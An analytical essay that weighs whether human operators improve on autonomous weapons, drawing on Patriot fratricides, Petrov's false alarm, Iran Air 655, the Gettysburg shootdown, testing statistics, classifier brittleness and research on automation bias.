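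People had foreseen much of this. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF system, Mode 4, had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Patriot crews had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about the risks of this kind of automation. The best candidate for a real surprise is that an interceptor launched at a phantom missile found a real aircraft instead. The shootdowns are therefore good evidence that machines mishandle unusual situations, but weaker evidence about situations that nobody foresaw. Tighter criteria or a repaired transponder could have prevented the Tornado deaths even if nobody had shown better judgment in the last minute.

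But knowing about a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. In December 2024, two decades after the Patriot findings, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea. Investigators recorded several kinds of IFF failure, including missing displays for Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

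### Repeated and simultaneous failures

Scharre concedes that having people in control did not save either aircraft in 2003, but he argues that it kept the errors from being repeated. The Hornet's loss had such odd causes that it probably would not have happened again, but another aircraft with a silent transponder could easily have flown a path like the Tornado's. Soon afterwards, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Scharre thinks a Patriot that nobody could stop might have shot down many more aircraft.

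The people who stopped the errors were mostly commanders acting between engagements. They first kept the launchers on standby, which lasted 11 days, until the misunderstood order to make them "ready". After the Hornet's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing on their own, even in self-defence. That worked, but Hawley says it effectively took Patriot out of the fight. He adds that it was lucky Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at the units. Commanders had time to react because Patriots made only 11 engagements in about a month. They could have switched off a fully autonomous weapon between engagements too, if they could still reach it. The number of repeated errors depends on how many shots the weapon takes before somebody learns that one was wrong.

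A person firing the weapon may not learn this in time either. At the start of March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed an unconfirmed report that a single Kuwaiti fighter had fired three missiles and hit all three. If that is right, its crew made the same mistake three times, presumably because nothing between the shots revealed that the first target was friendly.

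Scharre's warning that weapons with the same software could fail together is harder to answer. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. Suppose each of ten weapons has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking friendly forces on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten do so on the same day is 1 in 10^30. If one trigger sets off all ten, such as a new radar signal or a date, the chance is 1 in 1,000. The eight F-22s shared such a trigger when they crossed the date line.

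Human crews are not fully independent of one another either. In CENTCOM's account of the Hornet, operators at three sites made the same mistake because they treated one another's reports as confirmation. But that was a single engagement, and repeating it across a whole front would require misleading hundreds of crews at once, whereas a software flaw is already in every copy.

### Data unlike the training data

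Engineers build much of the newer target-recognition software by showing a neural network many labelled images and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match theirs, instead of writing criteria for what a tank looks like. Then they test it on images they held back, usually from the same collection. A high score shows that the network can label similar images, but it may be relying on the sand under the tanks in that collection rather than on their shape. If the sand is missing in the field, an ordinary classifier still has to pick one of the labels it knows, and it may pick the wrong one with high confidence. In a 2015 experiment that Scharre describes, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found that networks about as good as people at recognising objects also labelled static and wavy lines as animals, with more than 99.6 percent confidence.

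Armed forces rarely have many labelled pictures of an enemy's equipment, so engineers often use simulated ones. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) deals with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds pictures from radar echoes. A vehicle's radar picture varies with the sensor and with the position of the vehicle's moving parts, and simulators simplify the physics, so models trained on simulated images do not generalise well to real ones.

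But unfamiliar data does not always cause errors. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes fifty radar-image classifiers that on average performed very well on both simulated and real test images. The researchers also measured how far the networks' representations of the test images lay from those of the training data. For one network, about 70 percent of the simulated test images and about a quarter of the real ones counted as outliers, and for another, more than 90 percent of the simulated images did.

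That result is reassuring about accuracy, but it poses a problem for a popular safety proposal: having software pass unfamiliar images to a person. In this experiment, the software would have raised alarms constantly, mostly for images the classifiers could handle, and networks built for the same job would have raised them at very different rates. An operator who received that many false alarms might soon stop examining them closely.

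### Enemies who create edge cases on purpose

In civilian engineering, a fault that appears once in 100,000 cases will usually keep appearing about that often, but in war an enemy is looking for faults to exploit. Suppose that one tank in 100,000 carries a pattern of mud and shadow that makes a classifier label it a bus. Engineers could reasonably ignore a failure that rare. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every tank, and the classifier will then fail every time until somebody retrains it. Weapons will therefore usually encounter strange inputs more often than those inputs occur naturally.

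Painting a tank to fool a weapon only helps the tank escape. Scharre worries more about enemies turning a weapon on its own side. They could hack it, send it false data ("spoofing") or exploit its predictable reactions without touching its code, which he calls behavioural hacking. All three methods require the enemy to learn how the software behaves, so secrecy and frequent updates help. But an enemy that captures a weapon or survives enough attacks can learn a great deal, and can then use the same trick against every weapon with the same software.

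Scharre thinks people resist such tricks better because they can ignore orders that make no sense. A soldier who sees that the coordinates for an attack are those of their own base will assume there has been a mistake. That protects against crude deception, but enemies can also create situations that confuse people. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reported on an Iranian state television interview with three pilots who said that their intrusion into Kuwait had caused the confusion in which the F-15Es were lost. The claim may be false, since Iran has an obvious interest in making it. If it is true, the enemy created this edge case and misled a human pilot.

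### How much testing would be enough

A military could try to settle the matter by testing a weapon until it trusted it. Suppose that a weapon encounters friendly aircraft *n* times in trials and never attacks one. If its true error rate is *p* per encounter and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set that chance to 5 percent:

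(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, because a weapon with any higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every trial.

To show that a weapon's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the weapon fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

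Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be far too high for a large war. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units in 2003, and put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". If every unit had one chance to observe every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million. At that error rate, two million encounters would produce about 200 attacks on friendly aircraft. An air force would probably stop flying near such a weapon, though whether the rate is intolerable depends partly on how much harm the alternative would do.

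Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly one per million encounters. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about three million trials without an error. But when real targets are rare, even a tiny error rate can account for a large share of the shots. Patriot had only nine real missiles to shoot at, so the two friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of its 11 engagements.

The figure of one per million is also an average over very different encounters. Most friendly aircraft had working transponders or never flew towards a battery in a way that resembled a missile. The danger was much greater for a jet with a failed transponder descending towards a Patriot. Testers would have learned almost nothing about that danger by flying 30,000 aircraft with working transponders past the battery.

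The trials must therefore resemble the war, which is difficult to arrange. Nobody can stage 30,000 realistic live encounters. A computer can simulate that many fairly easily, but it can vary only what its designers thought to vary, and a simulator without the International Date Line would not have revealed the F-22's fault. Each significant software update also changes the weapon somewhat, so earlier trials no longer fully apply. An enemy can change tactics after the tests end.

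Tests are much better at exposing faults than at ruling them out. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested later Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had not trained for. The crews failed as well as the machines. The 3/*n* rule applies to crews too, and nobody has watched one crew through 30,000 realistic encounters. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The investigation is still under way, but the incident is a reminder that a lack of proof that a machine is safe does not mean human operators are safer.

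### Whether newer AI copes better

Much of the evidence for brittleness is old. Patriot used rules that engineers had adapted from a 1970s system, and the networks that labelled static as animals date from 2015. General-purpose AI models have since become far better at solving problems unlike those in their training data, and progress was especially rapid in 2025 and 2026. They can also draw on broad knowledge of the world. For example, a current model can recognise that a building is a church and explain why attacking it would be grave, which a program that only compares shapes with a stored picture of a radar cannot do. The claim that machines cannot adapt to anything new was reasonable when Scharre wrote in 2016, but it is now too strong.

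Success on novel problems doesn't show that a model would succeed in combat. A model working on a puzzle or a proof normally receives an accurate statement of the problem and has time to work on it, and often somebody can check the answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, with the aircraft wrongly labelled and no signal from its transponder. More reasoning ability might have helped them notice that missiles don't usually fly in pairs towards a friendly air base, but it could not have repaired the transponder. A model small and fast enough for a weapon may also be much weaker than the best models in a data centre.

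Studies of military perception address this question more directly. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) examines CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written descriptions. CLIP can classify a type of vehicle without a special set of labelled examples, which helps when a new enemy vehicle appears. But it learned mainly from good-quality internet pictures, so the researchers tested several versions on 18 classes of military vehicle while hiding parts of each image behind bars, black patches and artificial rain or snow. The tests show how performance changes as more of the vehicle is hidden, but not what happens when an enemy chooses which part to hide.

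Camouflage is closer to that case. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes tests on real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting and multispectral camouflage, which also works against sensors beyond visible light. The vehicles generally remained easy to see, but similar types were hard to tell apart because the camouflage covered the details that distinguish them. Such confusion could be deadly in battle, since the vehicles included the Russian T-90 tank as well as the German Leopard 2 and the American M1A2.

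The test also shows how far this research is from measuring rare failures. It used 303 camouflaged images, mostly close-up, ground-level views that the researchers had found on the web. By the 3/*n* rule, even a perfect score would only have shown an error rate below about 1 percent, and only for pictures of that kind. Images taken by a drone looking down from several kilometres away would be quite different. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) includes coping with new kinds of target, unseen conditions and electronic jamming among the requirements for radar recognition.

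AI may also help engineers find faults before an enemy does. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses models that combine vision and language to look for systematic mistakes by image classifiers in real-world conditions. Such a tool could show, for example, that most of a classifier's errors involve vehicles in snow, even if no engineer had thought to check. This helps engineers anticipate some failures they would otherwise miss, although the tool can only find patterns in the images people give it.

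Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, so Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* was too pessimistic in doubting that self-driving cars would ever cope with the endless edge cases of ordinary traffic. It pointed to companies that had given up by 2022. But the taxis' developers could drive the same streets for millions of miles and add each strange event to the training data. Schraagen's argument about war, which draws on Jon Lindsay, has held up better. Lindsay writes that AI relies on plentiful data and stable collective judgments, which are hard to come by in war. Unlike pedestrians, who don't change their appearance to fool a car, an army whose tanks keep getting hit has every reason to change how they look.

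Newer AI therefore probably reduces the number of situations that machines mishandle, but nobody has measured by how much in combat. It may also make the remaining failures harder to anticipate. Once investigators had explained how Patriot misclassified a descending jet as a missile, the Army could train crews to question that classification. If a model's errors follow no pattern that people recognise, operators will have much more trouble knowing when to doubt it.

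## Whether a person would judge better: Petrov, the Vincennes and other cases

Machines mishandle some unusual situations. This is a reason to keep an operator only if the operator would judge those situations better. The Patriot crews of 2003 did not, because they believed false tracks. Supporters of human control more often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who refused to believe his computer in 1983.

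### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". As he recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more missiles, one after another, and changed its message to "missile strike".

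Petrov knew several things that the software did not account for. Other specialists watching the American missile forces told him they had registered nothing. Soviet ground radar, which he trusted more than the satellites, had not confirmed a launch. He also expected a real attack to be massive. The Arms Control Association quotes him as saying that people who start a war "don't start it with only five missiles". Even the alert's high rating made him suspicious, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that one could do so in the circumstances.

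Procedure required Petrov to base his decision on the computer's readings. Instead he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He later said he had put the odds of being right at 50-50. He knew he had been right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

Petrov gave conflicting accounts of his motive. In 2015 he said he hadn't wanted to be responsible for starting a third world war (Shuster, 2017, *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*). But in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he says he had no time for such thoughts and was just deciding how far to trust the computer. If the second account is right, Petrov acted only as a check on the computer, and his decision is evidence of people's ability to diagnose faults rather than of their conscience.

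Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, accepts Petrov's account of the night but rejects the popular conclusion that he saved the world because Moscow would have launched its missiles on his word. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) examines the alarm in light of Soviet nuclear doctrine and command procedures. The Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, not to launch on a satellite warning. In the 1980s it was also working towards an option to launch while an attack was under way, but even under that option its leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

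Others could also have caught the mistake after Petrov. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more command centres, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, would have assessed it. Podvig is certain that somebody would have recognised it as false. If nobody had, the most drastic step available was a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, likewise told the Los Angeles Times that the leadership would have waited, but for radar confirmation.

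The incident still supports premise 3 in that a person used information the software did not use, and correctly rejected an alarm to which the software gave its highest rating. Podvig thinks this took courage, because the system's designers were proud that computers made the assessment, and because Petrov could not know what would follow if he confirmed the attack. But the incident is weaker evidence about people in general. Petrov said that his colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to obey, and that any of them would have raised the alarm. If he was right, the alarm was rejected only because he happened to be on duty that night.

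American officers caught similar errors by following procedure, so catching them did not depend on having an unusual person on duty. In 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow got into the live warning system. Before deciding on a response, officers checked the satellites that detect the heat of rocket exhausts and found no launches. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) describes this check as standard. The following year, a faulty computer chip caused displays to show two attacking missiles, then none, then 200. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers again reviewed the raw sensor data and found nothing.

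### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with about 290 people aboard, flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, Fogarty (1988) compared the system's data tapes with the crew's testimony and found that the two differed on almost every important point.

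| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb to almost 13,000 feet at missile launch | A descent towards the ship |
| Transponder | A civilian code throughout | A military code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots and rising |
| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway | Off the centre line that airliners normally followed |

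The military code probably came from another aircraft. The sailor responsible for identifying contacts had set his equipment to query transponders near Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military and civilian aircraft. He left it pointed there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Signals were traveling unusually far that day because of atmospheric conditions, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. He announced a possible F-14, and the crew continued to identify the airliner as one.

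The reported descent is harder to explain. A petty officer giving updates on the aircraft began calling out falling altitudes, although his own display must have shown a climb. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was convinced an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him.

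The captain, Will Rogers, was mostly occupied with a gunfight against Iranian boats. One of his ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment around the control room. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He had planned to shoot at 20 miles but held off. Someone called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, but the airliner's pilot was busy with the climb and probably never heard them. Rogers fired when the airliner was about ten miles away.

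Fogarty judged that Rogers had acted prudently on what people told him, but that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the ship's computers. The computers' data were correct, but crew members wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending. This is strong evidence against the assumption that a person adds good judgment to a machine's data.

But an autonomous Vincennes might still have shot down the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the report that Aegis could not identify aircraft types. A program that fired on any unidentified aircraft that left a military airfield, flew straight at the ship and ignored warnings would have destroyed Flight 655 even if it had the exact altitude. Crowe doubted that the crew's errors had changed the outcome, because the crew had no proof that the aircraft was harmless.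 But General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a descent might have been "pivotal".

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Two crew members thought it was a civilian flight, and the captain decided it was no threat. He noted that it was not emitting a fighter's radar signals, that F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and that its course would not bring it close to the Sides. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying at him and he was not in a gunfight. Still, two trained captains reached opposite conclusions about the same aircraft within about a minute of each other, so asking what "a person" would have decided means little.

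The crew of the Vincennes also repeated their mistakes after the shootdown, reporting that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending. Fogarty found that the airliner had passed through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe at first told the public that the plane had been diving and outside its air corridor. Without the tapes, investigators would have had several sincere witnesses who agreed with one another and were wrong. This is also a reason for some caution about Petrov's account, because historians know his reasoning that night mainly from interviews he gave years later.

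### Other airliners, and the Gettysburg

People have decided to fire on airliners. Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that the Soviets suspected of spying, killing all 269 people aboard. In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing 176 people.

The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg made a similar mistake on the night of 21–22 December 2024, hours after the first American strikes on the Houthis in Yemen during that deployment. They mistook American Super Hornets returning to their carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at two of them within about a minute. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship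 had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

This time the equipment really had failed. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening, and the sailors on watch didn't know about the ship's IFF faults. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes.

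Investigators nevertheless called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", because the information available to him, taken as a whole, pointed to friendly aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also blamed people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology and not voicing their concerns. The strike group's lawyer, who saw friendly symbols where the supposed missile had been, was among the first to notice the error. Then somebody radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

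The Vincennes' crew should have trusted their displays more, but that advice would have been wrong for the Gettysburg's crew, who trusted theirs too much. Neither crew knew whether to trust their displays, and a person has to know that to improve on the machine.

### Why these cases give no error rate

Counting the disasters attributed to people and to machines would not show which judge better. Calculating an error rate also requires knowing how many decisions were correct, and nobody keeps a record of every airliner that a crew correctly ignored.

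In Fogarty's figures for the Persian Gulf, the share of airliners that American crews shot down depends heavily on whether one counts only the airliners they challenged or all those that flew by. Between 2 June and 2 July 1988, American forces there radioed 150 challenges to aircraft, only two of them to commercial flights. Counting Flight 655 as the third, crews shot down one of the three airliners they challenged, or 33 percent. But at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the region's air-traffic control centre in a single week that July. If that week was typical, about 8,000 airliners flew by in the same period, and crews shot down roughly 0.01 percent of them.

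People and machines also tend to get different cases. Suppose a machine handles 10,000 easy engagements and makes ten mistakes, while people handle 100 hard ones and also make ten. The machine's error rate is 0.1 percent and the people's is 10 percent. But if the machine would have made 20 mistakes in the hard cases, people are the better choice for those. We can find out only by giving both the same cases, which has rarely happened.

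It is also often unclear whether to blame the person or the machine. On the Gettysburg, faulty equipment misled people who then misjudged the situation, so the jet's shootdown could count as either's error. Mistaken shootdowns are more likely to become known than good decisions, because they leave wreckage and lead to official inquiries, while an operator who dismisses a false track usually leaves no evidence. Petrov's story stayed secret until after the Soviet Union collapsed. The known cases therefore show that people can judge very well or very badly, but not how often they do either.

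### Real soldiers and ideal ones

Some people who have made such a mistake still want a person to decide. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

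Ramos thinks that AI might have prevented this by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he would use it only to inform the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in orderly airspace, but argues that they cannot replace human judgment in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to use the child's behaviour and the context to tell which.

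His own mistake supports the first half of this position better than the second. It shows that an experienced leader with several sources of information can still be wrong, but not that a machine would have done worse. Perhaps he was wrong because the sources were less independent than they seemed, since snipers who have heard that the enemy is approaching may be quicker to see one. Ramos also told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own. Having someone to answer for a mistake is a serious reason to want a person in charge, but it doesn't mean that a person would make fewer mistakes.

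In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller discusses a scene much like Ramos's. A soldier comes across children pointing realistic toy guns while their mother looks on in fear. Critics of autonomous weapons say only a human would understand what was happening. Heller lists what the soldier must do: see that the mother is afraid, not angry, see that the children are playing, infer that they are not taking part in the fighting, and lower the weapon in time to avoid shooting them in self-defence. A mistake at any step may kill the children. If the soldier had a 90 percent chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, the chance of getting all four right would be only about 66 percent.

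Heller then supposes that the soldier is a frightened recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die, and that the boys are fifteen. He does not deny that people can read intentions in ways that machines can't, and he accepts that some situations may require a human. But he objects that critics compare real machines with an ideal soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and controls fear.

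He supports this with experiments in which people had to decide quickly whether to shoot. Joshua Correll and colleagues showed police officers brief images of Black and white men holding guns or harmless objects such as phones and wallets. The officers wrongly shot Black men more often than white men. They distinguished guns from other objects equally well whatever the man's race, but needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. In a similar study, American military cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing the faces of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.

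These results distinguish between how well someone can tell a threat from a non-threat and how much evidence they require before firing. Fear, stereotypes or an intelligence warning can make someone require less evidence without affecting their ability to identify threats. Software also has a firing threshold, but people set it in advance, and it does not drop because a friend has died. People can still set it badly, and software that has learned from biased human decisions may reproduce the bias.

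The experiments measured split-second reactions to pictures, so they are weak evidence of how an officer with several minutes and a telephone would decide. They also did not test a machine on the same task. Heller predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. He may be right, but he is comparing current soldiers with future machines, which is as uneven as the comparison he criticises.

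### The novelty objection

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes a related argument in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute. He imagines a case in which intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so soldiers must look for further clues, such as where a van is, when it moves and whether it is behaving unusually for the area. Defenders of human control say that nobody can reduce this judgment to rules. Santoro answers that if the clues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Otherwise, he argues, the person is relying on intuition distorted by stress and fatigue, which is a poor basis for deciding to kill someone.

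Defenders may reply that combat is too varied for any set of training data to cover. Santoro takes this concern seriously but thinks it applies to people as well. If a case is so new that a model trained on extensive data can't handle it, he sees no reason to expect a single tired operator, with seconds to decide, to do better. He would rather depend on rules that people settled before the fighting starts.

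The objection defeats premise 3 if the premise means that people are good at new situations simply because they are people. But a situation that is new to a model is not always new to a person. Petrov had presumably never seen five missiles on that screen before, but he knew enough about nuclear war to find the number absurd. A working weapon may also lack a capability that is possible in principle. Engineers could have programmed the satellite system to flag a five-missile attack as doubtful, but somebody had to think of it first. Rules settled in advance have the same weakness, unless they are general enough to cover cases that their writers never imagined.

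A better reason to expect more from the operator is that the operator may have independent information. Suppose that an alarm leaves a 50 percent chance that an attack is real, and that a second sensor would detect 90 percent of real launches and never raises a false alarm. If the second sensor detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls to

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9 percent.

If the second sensor could not have detected the missiles yet, it would show nothing whether or not there was an attack, so the chance of an attack stays at 50 percent. Soviet radar picked up missiles only well after launch, so the lack of a radar detection in the first minutes should have reassured Petrov very little. The specialists watching the American missile forces gave him better evidence.

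Santoro allows for this reply, because the operator he distrusts has "no more information than the system itself possesses". But software can do the same calculation if engineers connect the second sensor, so the person has an advantage only while the software lacks that information. Extra information can also mislead. The Vincennes' officers knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, that intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July, and that an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the USS Stark the year before. All of this was true and none of it was in the radar data, but it made the wrong answer more convincing.

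An operator might also help without judging better than the machine, provided that the two make different mistakes. Suppose a machine wrongly labels 1 percent of airliners as hostile, and an operator who is less accurate on average independently catches 90 percent of those errors. Together they would attack 0.1 percent of airliners. If the operator believes every label, the rate stays at 1 percent. The Gettysburg's crew came close to this, because their information about aircraft came from the equipment that was failing. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but investigators could not establish that they had reached that view independently.

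Defenders of human control also value a person's ability to question an order, as the aircrew over Serbia did when they saw a church at the coordinates headquarters had supplied. Rank and training often suppress this ability. Petrov thought his colleagues would have obeyed the computer. The only person on the Vincennes who suggested that the aircraft was commercial got a raised hand in reply, and the Navy found that too few people on the Gettysburg had challenged what was happening. An organisation that keeps people in its weapon systems for their independent judgment has to train them to speak up and listen when they do.

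Finally, a person who does not understand a situation can choose not to fire, but so can a machine that holds fire by default, and in either case holding fire is only sometimes safe. If Podvig is right, Petrov could report a malfunction fairly safely because other people and sensors would have detected a real attack before anyone had to respond. Rogers had already waited once, at 20 miles, and believed he would be unable to stop an attack on his ship if he waited much longer.

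## Whether an operator would notice and act in time

Petrov and the captain of the Vincennes both knew they had a decision to make. An operator supervising a weapon that is nearly always right may not realize there is a decision to make, because a rare bad recommendation can look much like the good ones. So Premise 4, that a person will notice the problem and act in time, can fail even for an operator who would judge the case well if a colleague pointed it out.

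In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants, argued that designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask the same people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator is left to monitor the system, which people do badly, and to do whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Bainbridge added that operators of very reliable systems get the least practice at taking over, so the most successful automation may need the most spending on training.

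### Long watches and rare targets

During the Second World War the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators missed submarines. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist, sat volunteers in front of a blank clock face for two hours. A pointer moved round it in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once, and the volunteers had to report each double jump. They missed about 16 percent in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second, then their performance roughly levelled off. They missed jumps that were not hard to see because they had stopped watching closely enough.

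Commanders can reduce this problem by changing the watch every half-hour, but that doesn't make the events less rare, and people who rarely find anything learn to give up searching sooner. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

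Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many such misses are slips in pressing the button. Someone who has pressed "nothing there" fifty times in a row may press it again a moment before seeing the target. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, people no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones. But Wolfe and other colleagues later used more complicated, baggage-like pictures and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. A "confirm attack" button might therefore let an operator correct a slip, but it won't help one who stopped looking too early.

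Professionals with a strong reason to care also miss rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer to a clinic's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers, but only 12 percent when they read the same images in a set where half the cases showed cancer. A weapon operator's rare cases may be far rarer than cancer in a screening clinic, and these experiments did not measure how often people miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 engagements.

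Some of this reluctance to see a problem is reasonable inference. Suppose that one recommended target in 10,000 is civilian, and that the operator notices a detail 100 times as common at civilian sites as at military ones. The detail raises the probability that the target is civilian from 0.01 percent to about 1 percent. An operator who asks only which explanation is more likely will approve the attack and will be right about 99 times in 100. To veto it, the operator must also consider how terrible attacking a civilian target would be, and must work for commanders who will tolerate many unnecessary vetoes.

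### What operators forget

An operator who notices something wrong still has to know what to do. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' hand flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. A weapon operator in the fail-safe role depends mostly on the kinds of skills the pilots had more trouble with.

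Doctors may lose the skill of spotting abnormalities even faster. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced specialists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent in the examinations they did without it. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop. If the AI caused the drop, a few months of using it made experienced doctors noticeably worse at finding growths without it.

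An operator who takes over also needs to know what is currently happening. Bainbridge observed that plant operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the aircrew over Serbia had 12 seconds. The aircrew didn't have to catch up first because they were already steering the weapon and watching its picture, but someone supervising several automatic weapons at once would have to.

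### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. It can cause errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both with students doing a simplified flying task in which the gauges were always correct. Students without a computer aid responded to 97 percent of a set of events shown on the gauges. Students with the aid responded to only 59 percent of the same events when it failed to flag them. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students took it about 65 percent of the time.

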